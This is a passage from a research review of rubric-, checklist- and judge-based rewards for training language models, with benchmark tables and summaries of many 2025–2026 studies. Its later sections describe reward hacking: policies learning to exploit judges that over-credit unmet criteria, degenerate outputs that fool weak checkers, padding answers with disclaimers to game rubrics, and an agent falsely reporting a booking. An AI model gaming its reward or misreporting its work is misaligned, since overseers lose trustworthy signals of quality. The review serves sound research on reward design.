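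Two of the scorers were trained reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion). Another was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge that gave each response one overall score. The checklist method used its small programs and the same Qwen model.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
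| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist feedback | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions. The FollowBench figure is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and report how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's.

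The abstract reports gains over the starting model of 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Checklist feedback beat the better of the two reward models by 4.9 points on FollowBench, 2.6 on IFEval and only 0.6 on InFoBench, but trailed Skywork by 0.5 on Arena-Hard and 8.6 on AlpacaEval. Longer responses tend to win on AlpacaEval, but Skywork also led on the length-corrected version, 41.5 to 37.1.

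The paper's title overstates its results, because checklists were better for following detailed instructions while Skywork was better for general requests. Still, training with checklists was the only method that improved on the starting model on all five benchmarks. Training with either reward model lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench.

The 0.6-point lead on InFoBench is too small to be meaningful, because two evaluations of the same checklist-trained model differed by 2.6 points. The released model's original score was 84.1, but Liu, Xu and colleagues got 81.5 when they re-ran it in *OpenRubrics*. Their score for the starting model was also lower, at 76.0, so the gain over the starting model holds up.

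The most useful row in the table for comparing stated and unstated criteria is the judge without a checklist. It used the same model and nearly the same instructions as the checklist version, but the checklist version did better on every benchmark, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. The programs account for only part of that difference. On FollowBench, removing them reduced the checklist result from 75.3 to 73.8, still well above the 70.3 for the judge without a checklist.

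Checklist quality also mattered. When the researchers used the directly extracted checklists instead, the FollowBench score fell to 72.8 and the IFEval score to 76.9, slightly below the starting model. The InFoBench score hardly changed. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, training with checklist feedback produced a FollowBench score of 51.7, compared with 55.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on chat data.

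### Less noise or more information

Bhattarai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect criteria to help. Suppose that a judge makes a random error on each criterion, that the errors are independent, and that each has variance $\tau^2$. Under weighted-sum scoring, the variance of the reward is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{\tau^2}{M_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

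where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. If all the weights are equal, $M_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is just the number of criteria. For the fever rubric in the previous section, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, it is about 3.5. Four narrow questions would then give a reward with less than a third of the noise variance of a single question. As Bhattarai and colleagues point out, this works only for independent errors. A judge that is too generous on every criterion will still be too generous on average.

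They also argue that criteria allow partial credit. A pass-or-fail check gives the same zero to a nearly right response and a hopeless one, so the policy has little to learn from early in training, when most responses fail. This is a good argument against pass-or-fail rewards but a weaker one against a mark out of ten, which can already give partial credit.

Noise reduction can't be the main reason for the gains in the experiments above. Whole-rubric scoring uses a single rating, with no averaging, but it did slightly better than weighted-sum scoring. Viswanathan's judge without a checklist averaged 25 samples of its overall score, which should remove much of the random noise. Yet the policy trained on that score did worse than the starting model on all five benchmarks, though only barely on Arena-Hard.

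### Judging with and without criteria

If criteria help by telling the judge what to look for, they should make its verdicts more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on 3,027 pairs of responses to HealthBench prompts. Each pair contained an answer that clinicians had approved and a version that the researchers had used o3 to make worse, for example by removing a dose or a safety warning. They measured how often judges of different sizes rated the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for every judge, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less than those written with them.

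This test favored rubrics. The reference answers were probably the same clinician-approved answers, and a rubric written from an answer tends to list the details that o3 removed. Also, a pair counts as correct only if one rating is strictly higher, so a judge that rates both responses equally gets no credit. Rubrics may have helped partly by breaking such ties.

Liu and colleagues ran a broader test across ten categories of response comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 when it judged directly and 71.3 when it used rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini. Nearly half of that improvement came from one category, precise instruction following, where the score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. Rubrics lowered the judge's score from 89.6 to 79.6 on ordinary chat comparisons and from 73.5 to 69.9 on comparisons from HealthBench. So the improvement that Gunjal and colleagues found at every judge size doesn't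 extend to every judge or every kind of comparison.

The main result of *OpenRubrics* is that its trained 8-billion-parameter judge, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1 on the ten categories, while the best rubric-free judge of similar size scored 61.7. To build the training data, Liu and colleagues showed a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asked for criteria that explained the difference. They kept only the criteria that led the model to choose the preferred response.

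Some of that gap may not be due to rubrics. Rubric-RM is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, whereas RM-R1, the judge that scored 61.7, is built on the older Qwen2.5. The main comparison doesn't include a Qwen3-8B judge fine-tuned on the same preferences without rubrics, which would have isolated their effect. Qwen3-8B scored only 57.7 when it wrote and applied rubrics without fine-tuning, so using rubrics did not remove the need to train the judge.

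Only a training run can show whether a reward is good for training, because a scorer that judges responses more accurately does not necessarily train a better model. Viswanathan and colleagues compared ArmoRM with their own checklist scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer agrees with known preferences. ArmoRM scored 96.9 on chat and 90.5 on safety, while the checklist scores reached 90.0 and 71.4. Yet the model trained with the checklists followed instructions better than the one trained with ArmoRM.

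### Rubric judges as training rewards

Liu and colleagues used Rubric-RM to train a policy, again with DPO and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy scored 79.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.0 for policies trained with Skywork or ArmoRM. The other results were closer. On InFoBench it scored 83.0, just below ArmoRM's 83.5. On Arena-Hard it scored 52.9, below Skywork's 55.1, but it beat Skywork after correction for style. On HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM trained on science data raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8, while ArmoRM raised it to 22.5.

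Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Rubric-ARM, uses reinforcement learning to train two models in alternation. One writes rubrics, and the other uses them to choose between two responses. Each model receives a reward when the choice matches the preference in the data.

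They then trained the same Qwen policy with GRPO, using either Rubric-ARM or RM-R1 to compare each new response with a standard one from the policy. Averaged over three benchmarks, the starting model scored 46.8, the policy trained on RM-R1 scored 52.3, and the one trained on Rubric-ARM scored 55.4. The gain includes IFEval, where programs check the responses, so agreement between judges does not fully explain it.

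RM-R1 isn't a purely holistic reward, however, because it reasons at length before choosing and may bring up its own criteria. Rubric-ARM is also the more accurate judge, averaging 74.8 on the reward-model benchmarks against 61.7 for the better of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models. A rubric-free judge as accurate as Rubric-ARM might have closed the gap.

### Evidence on reward hacking

All these results concern benchmark performance, so they don't show whether criteria reduce reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that they do, because splitting the objective into explicit parts keeps a reward model from treating noise and superficial features as signs of overall quality. Gunjal and colleagues motivate their method similarly, noting that preference-based reward models tend to pick up on length and formatting. But they did not train a policy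 on such a reward model or measure reward hacking.

The other comparisons report benchmark scores after training. A final score above the starting point does not show whether the policy is still improving or peaked earlier and has begun to decline. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking in early runs that produced overviews instead of responses, but they did not compare its frequency across rewards. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may have learned to exploit its judge, because judges from the same family scored it in both training and validation.

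Other researchers have directly measured reward hacking under rubric rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge during training to find where they diverge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and Mahmoud and colleagues both report that responses from some rubric-trained policies lose to the untrained model's when judges see no rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes rubric rewards as exploitable in the same way as learned reward models. Stated criteria don't prevent reward hacking, but they could still reduce it.

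Settling that would require training one policy on each kind of reward, with the same prompts and judge, and tracking the quality of both with the same independent measure. A literature search in October 2026 found no such experiment, and no comparison of the two rewards on a policy with many more than 8 billion parameters.

The results of Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because AlpacaEval reports scores with and without a correction for length. Training on Rubric-ARM raised the uncorrected score by 22.7 points but the corrected one by only 8.6. For RM-R1, the gains were 19.7 and 6.5. The correction removed well over half of the apparent improvement for both judges, and the explicit rubric made little difference to that share. The same paper also reports scores for OnlineRubrics, a method that keeps writing new criteria during training. Its policy's uncorrected score rose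 from 33.5 to 55.0, but its corrected score fell from 36.2 to 30.4.

Rubrics learned from human preferences could reproduce the habits that researchers hoped to avoid. If people in the data preferred longer or more polished answers, a rubric writer earns more reward for criteria that favour such answers. Liu and colleagues accept that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data.

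*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts surface features in the responses of policies trained with different rubric rewards. The starting policy's responses had 10 closings and 17 headings. GRPO training on Rubric-ARM raised these to 133 closings and 117 headings. Training on Rubric-RM resulted in 17 closings and 58 headings. The paper's own rubric method, which scores each response separately, resulted in 23 closings and 43 headings.

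## When the judge credits criteria that are not met

A judge over-credits a response when it marks an unmet criterion as met, and a policy can learn to exploit this. If a judge passes the criterion "says when the baby needs urgent care" whenever a response mentions a doctor, the policy can earn the credit without giving the advice. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from over-crediting. They separated this from gaming that can happen even with an accurate judge, when the rubric leaves out something important.

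### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each run, the reward came from a single training judge's verdicts. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged responses from checkpoints saved during training. The panel did not affect the policy's weights. It used the same instructions, rubrics and reward formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two rewards comes from differences in their verdicts.

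The researchers chose the training judges by comparing each candidate's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each field. In the table, "over-credited" is the share of all criteria that the candidate accepted but the majority rejected, and "missed" is the share that the candidate rejected but the majority accepted.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Over-credited, medical | Over-credited, science | Missed, medical | Missed, science |
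|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and trained one policy with each judge in each field. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice of weak judge, since Gunjal and colleagues used it for their main experiments.

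Despite 82.9% agreement, more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits are false by a rough calculation, because the untrained policy met few of the criteria. The policy's panel reward on medical prompts was about 0.25, so it met roughly 25 of every 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini would miss about 7 of those and wrongly accept about 10 others, so about 10 of its 28 credits would be false. By the same calculation, 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits would be false.

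### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected verdicts on the policy's responses to 300 fixed test prompts. The exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint. It is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\mathrm{rate}_t = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, n_c(t)\, u_c(t)}{\sum_{c} w_c\, n_c(t)}$$

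The index $c$ runs over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. The indicator $n_c(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $u_c(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion at checkpoint $t$. Both indicators are 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
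|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| B | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| C | 2 | not met | met | 1 |
| D | 4 | met | met | 0 |

A, B and C are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. Of these, the whole panel rejects only B, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The panel also rejects D, but D doesn't count because it isn't newly credited. C doesn't count as an error because one panel member accepts it. A majority rule would have given 50%, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

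### What happened during training

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains in each field. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

In medicine, these figures are close to what the rough calculation predicts for the start of training (36% for the weak judge and 18% for the strong one). In science, both rates were higher than predicted. The strong judge's medical rate therefore looks like its ordinary error rate, whereas the weak judge's rate rose far above its starting level.

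A rising rate can mean that false credits are increasing, that real improvements are running out, or both. The medical policy trained with the weak judge did run out of real improvements, according to the panel. Its panel reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while its reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

HealthBench gave a similar result with different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply a loss of about 19%. With the strong judge, the policy reached 31.9% at step 350 and still scored 31.6% at step 450. The policy trained with the weak judge still ended above its starting score, so over-crediting wasted much of the training but not all of it.

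The problem also appeared in larger policies. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The researchers trained each configuration only once because of the cost, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown. The similar climb at three sizes makes chance a less likely explanation for the result with the weak judge on medical prompts, but the researchers did not compare model sizes on science prompts or with the strong judge.

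### Errors that a policy can learn

A judge can make many mistakes without teaching the policy to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, explain why with a simple model. Let $r^{*}$ be 1 if a response really deserves credit and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\rho^{+}$ be the chance that the judge credits an undeserving response and $\rho^{-}$ the chance that it rejects a deserving one. If the errors depend on nothing else, the average verdict is

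$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^{*}] = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\, r^{*}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the first term. The difference in reward between a good response and a bad one keeps its sign but is multiplied by $1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$, so the policy still learns to favor good responses, only more slowly. With $\rho^{+} = 0.2$ and $\rho^{-} = 0.1$, the difference shrinks to 70% of its true size.

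Models often tolerate this kind of noise well. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30%.

The model no longer applies when the errors depend on something the policy can change. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tested this with a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A policy trained with this checker got 0.6% of answers correct, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

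A rubric judge that passes a criterion whenever a response mentions the right topic makes an error that the policy can learn to exploit by mentioning more topics. Testing a judge before training can therefore give false reassurance. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They add that nobody has directly measured this decline during reinforcement learning.

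### Checking the panel against people

All the exploitation rates assume that the panel is right when it unanimously rejects a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against about 3,200 criterion-level verdicts from experts in each field. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so it was also less accurate when measured against the experts' verdicts.

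GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. Requiring a unanimous rejection did little better, at 80.5 and 80.3. So when the strong judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. Some of the remaining exploitation under the strong judge, perhaps much of it, could be panel error. The test also doesn't cover the responses most likely to fool a judge, because the experts judged responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rather than from the trained policies.

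Scores around 80 may be close to the highest that experts' labels allow. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, two experts who marked the same criteria reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

Using three models from different companies helps less than it seems to, because models make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how well five model judges agree with three people and how well those people agree with each other. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on a task with verifiable answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on two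 subjective rubrics. Criteria about medical facts are probably closer to the verifiable task than criteria about tone or clarity are.

Judges are sometimes stricter than human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a criterion as unmet, but only 22% to 49% when the experts marked it as met. The paper suggests this is because people and models treat partly met criteria differently. So where a judge appears to over-credit partial answers, some experts might agree with it rather than with a stricter panel.

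### Three kinds of error

For each false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, and had it describe in one sentence why the judge was wrong. They grouped these descriptions into three types, and a smaller model sorted all 53,447 cases into these types.

One criterion in their data requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The invented responses below show how a judge could wrongly credit this criterion in each way.

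| Error type | Share of cases | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin concentration falls even though the body makes more red cells." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | "Blood volume and composition change during pregnancy." |

The first response leaves out the dilution. The second leaves out two facts, though a doctor could work them out from it. The third is merely about the same subject.

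In most errors on compound criteria, the response was missing a required part, which happened in 32.9% of all cases. Only about 3% involved a list that was too short, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three. When judges matched loosely, they more often accepted a response on the right general topic (21.1% of all cases) than one that stated a different but related fact.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of judging with rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. The errors may also partly reflect these particular rubrics. Both judges used the same RubricHub criteria, and if many of those criteria have two parts, any judge would make many of its errors on two-part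 criteria.

Careful instructions are not enough to prevent these errors. The judge in these experiments was told to pass a criterion only if every part was met, with an exception for examples introduced by phrases like "such as". The most common error was still passing a criterion when part of it was missing.

### Using a better judge

Replacing the judge is the only remedy that Mahmoud and colleagues tested in training, and it worked well. They note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason people still train with weak judges. The cheaper GPT-OSS-20B might do nearly as well. It agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

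In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the authors checked 664 of GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts on responses that the policy wrote between training steps 20 and 200, and agreed with 89.3% of them. This is more reassuring than a test on an untrained policy's responses, but the overall figure could hide a decline in agreement between early and late steps.

A model's size doesn't reliably indicate how well it judges. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria. Gupta and Joshi also describe tests in which researchers gave judges meaningless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. When one such judge supplied the training reward, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".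 Before training, a developer should test a candidate judge on bad responses, including meaningless ones.

Spending more on the same judge seems to help less. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges assessed all of a prompt's criteria in a single call, and judging each criterion in its own call changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Across several judges and datasets in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), separate calls cost about 1.6 to 1.8 times as much, far less than the increase in the number of calls. Without providers' discounts for text they have already processed, the ratio would still be only about 1.8 to 2.4. Only two of 27 comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy, both gains of about 6 points. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research in which separate calls tended to help with essays and instruction following, so the benefit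 may depend on the task.

### Splitting compound criteria

If judges overlook half of a two-part criterion, the obvious fix is to split it into two criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. Its guidelines recommend a separate criterion for each fact. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines an atomic criterion as having exactly one requirement that a response can fail independently.

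Splitting a criterion also changes the reward. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines this for HealthBench, dividing a criterion's points equally among its parts. If the original required both A and B, a response with only A used to earn nothing and now earns half the points, so scores should rise. If the original accepted either A or B, a response with only A used to earn full points and now earns half, so scores should fall. Both effects reverse for penalties.

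If a judge ignores missing parts, splitting an "A and B" criterion should reduce false credit from the full amount to half. Half credit is reasonable for one of the two facts about Washington, but not for a drug's name without the warning that makes it safe to take. *From Structure to Validity* therefore treats every part as necessary when it splits a criterion.

The alternative is to keep the criterion whole and let the judge call it partly met, but this makes verdicts less reliable. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), macro-F1 between judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a third option gives people and judges more ways to disagree.

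Splitting compound criteria directly targets only about a third of the errors. More precise wording could help with loose matching, and Shan and Shao report evidence that smaller judges need more precise rubrics than larger ones. However, rewording a rubric until models agree on it doesn't necessarily make them right. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. If the same happened in training, the exploitation rate would fall because the training judge had moved closer to the panel, without either becoming more accurate.

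### Giving the judge hidden source material

A judge that knows the subject poorly may accept a plausible statement in place of the correct one. Bhattarai and colleagues try to prevent this by giving their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the source passage that they hide from the policy. The judge can read up to 50,000 characters of source text, and each criterion comes with required elements, a scoring guide and expected keywords. If the judge's output is unreadable, the response receives a score of zero.

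The policy can't copy the passage, and the judge can check a claim against it instead of relying on memory. This should help most with loose matching and false statements. It is less likely to help with a missing part, because judges overlook parts even though the criterion lists them. The expected keywords could even make things worse if the judge treats their presence as proof that the response makes the required claim.

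Bhattarai and colleagues did not train a comparison policy whose judge lacked the passages. Their policy's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the training judge gave both scores, and they have not checked that judge against people or other judges.

Evidence from outside training suggests that reference material helps the judge. *RAVEL* (2026) removes parts of a judge's set-up and measures how often the judge still prefers the same piece of writing as human raters. Removing the high-quality reference text lowered agreement the most, more than removing the rubric.

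*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judges that broke an answer into individual claims with judges that assessed it as a whole against a reference. On two datasets where the right verdict depended on completeness, judging the answer as a whole was more accurate for every model and used less text. Checking each claim in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. On a small set of 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, judging claim by claim was more accurate.

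### Tuning the judge's rubric against over-crediting

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) improved a judge's rubric by showing a model the judge's mistakes. They used records of AI agents handling customer-service requests, where a program checked whether the agent had completed the task. A Qwen2.5-7B judge started with a general rubric. A model then read the cases the judge got wrong, together with the true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric to describe the evidence the judge should have noticed. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes on a separate set of cases.

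In one case, an agent told a customer that a flight was booked although the booking system had returned a payment error. The judge passed the agent under the general rubric but failed it under the tuned one, which requires evidence that the agent fulfilled the request.

The overall improvement was small. Out of 52 failed tasks, the judge wrongly passed nine with the general rubric and six with the tuned one. This is a reduction of a third and rests on three cases, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "about half as often". Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a judge that failed every task would have scored 83.9%. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful tasks. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

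The method also needs true outcomes to learn from, which experts would have to supply for medical advice or essays. Labelling a few hundred verdicts would still cost much less than labelling every training prompt. Quinn and colleagues used their rubric only to evaluate agents. A policy trained against it would keep producing new kinds of response, including some that the judge wrongly credits in ways the labelled cases never covered.

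## When the criteria leave out what matters

A policy can game a rubric even when the judge gets every verdict right, because a response can earn full marks while lacking an important quality that no criterion covers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two small examples. In one, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. In the other, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating what the definition should contain, so a wrong definition passes. A more accurate judge would still give full marks to the answer about Paris, because it meets the only criterion. Such a judge might catch the wrong definition, but only by working out what the criterion's author had in mind.

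### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of gaming in the medical policy they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Over-crediting had stayed low in that run, so a loss of quality would suggest a problem with the rubrics. They used the three frontier models from their reference panel to compare the untrained model's responses with the final policy's on 500 prompts.

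These judges preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they did not see it. An appendix gives counts for the 432 prompts without ties, which work out to slightly higher shares of 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those prompts, the judges chose the trained policy's response when they used the rubric and the untrained model's when they did not see it, while the reverse happened on eight.

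The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges rated the trained policy higher for completeness but lower overall. A weak training judge made the decline worse. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

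"Rubric-free" is slightly inaccurate for these judges, because their instructions defined each quality in the table and told them to pay special attention to factual correctness. The instructions also said that a response listing many items with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's responses closely matched the first kind, so judges without this guidance might have scored them higher.

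The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring how common they are. A response with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so its rating would have fallen even if the share of wrong claims had stayed the same. Counting errors is defensible, because patients have reason to care how many false statements an answer contains. But the drop of 0.85 doesn't show that a larger share of the policy's claims were wrong.

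The results also don't show what doctors would have preferred, because Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria against experts but did not check its overall preferences that way.

### Presence and absence criteria

A presence criterion rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while an absence criterion requires it to avoid an error or an unwanted feature. To see which kind the rubrics relied on, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts.

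| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
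| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither kind. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how people and models write rubrics. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be false, bloated, off topic or overconfident.

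The reward therefore strongly favored adding material and did little to penalize careless additions. By a rough calculation from the table, the policy's progress on presence criteria raised its reward by about 13 points out of 100, while its decline on absence criteria lowered it by 0.2. Violating every absence criterion it originally met would have lowered the reward by about 4.4 points, only a third of the gain from presence criteria.

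Safety disclaimers improved the most, by 34.9 points. A sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits at the end of almost any medical answer. Specific claims, which require some knowledge relevant to the question, rose by 12.5 points.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked each prompt across eight checkpoints and compared its results with that prompt's own average, because pooling all the prompts would be misleading when hard questions lead to both fewer met criteria and more errors. When responses to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), though the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). Meeting absence criteria was not correlated with length. However, any two quantities that rise steadily during training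 will correlate in this kind of analysis, whether or not one causes the other.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training again with more weight on absence criteria, which would be a direct test. The weighted sum may also be partly at fault, because it lets extra content make up for an error.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But they tested the same policy, which had never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its responses were better on these prompts. A simpler explanation is that the responses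 became only 1.7 times as long here, compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

This policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points during training, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model. So in other studies too, a higher score on a rubric-based benchmark is weak evidence that a fix has stopped this kind of gaming.

### Adding absence criteria

The obvious fix is to add absence criteria, but it isn't clear which ones. A narrow criterion, such as not placing France in Asia, is easy to check but covers only one of countless possible errors. A broad criterion, such as containing no medical errors, covers them all, but the judge needs enough medical knowledge to find them, and a cheap judge may not be good enough. The pitfall criteria that Gunjal and colleagues tried made no difference to their HealthBench score.

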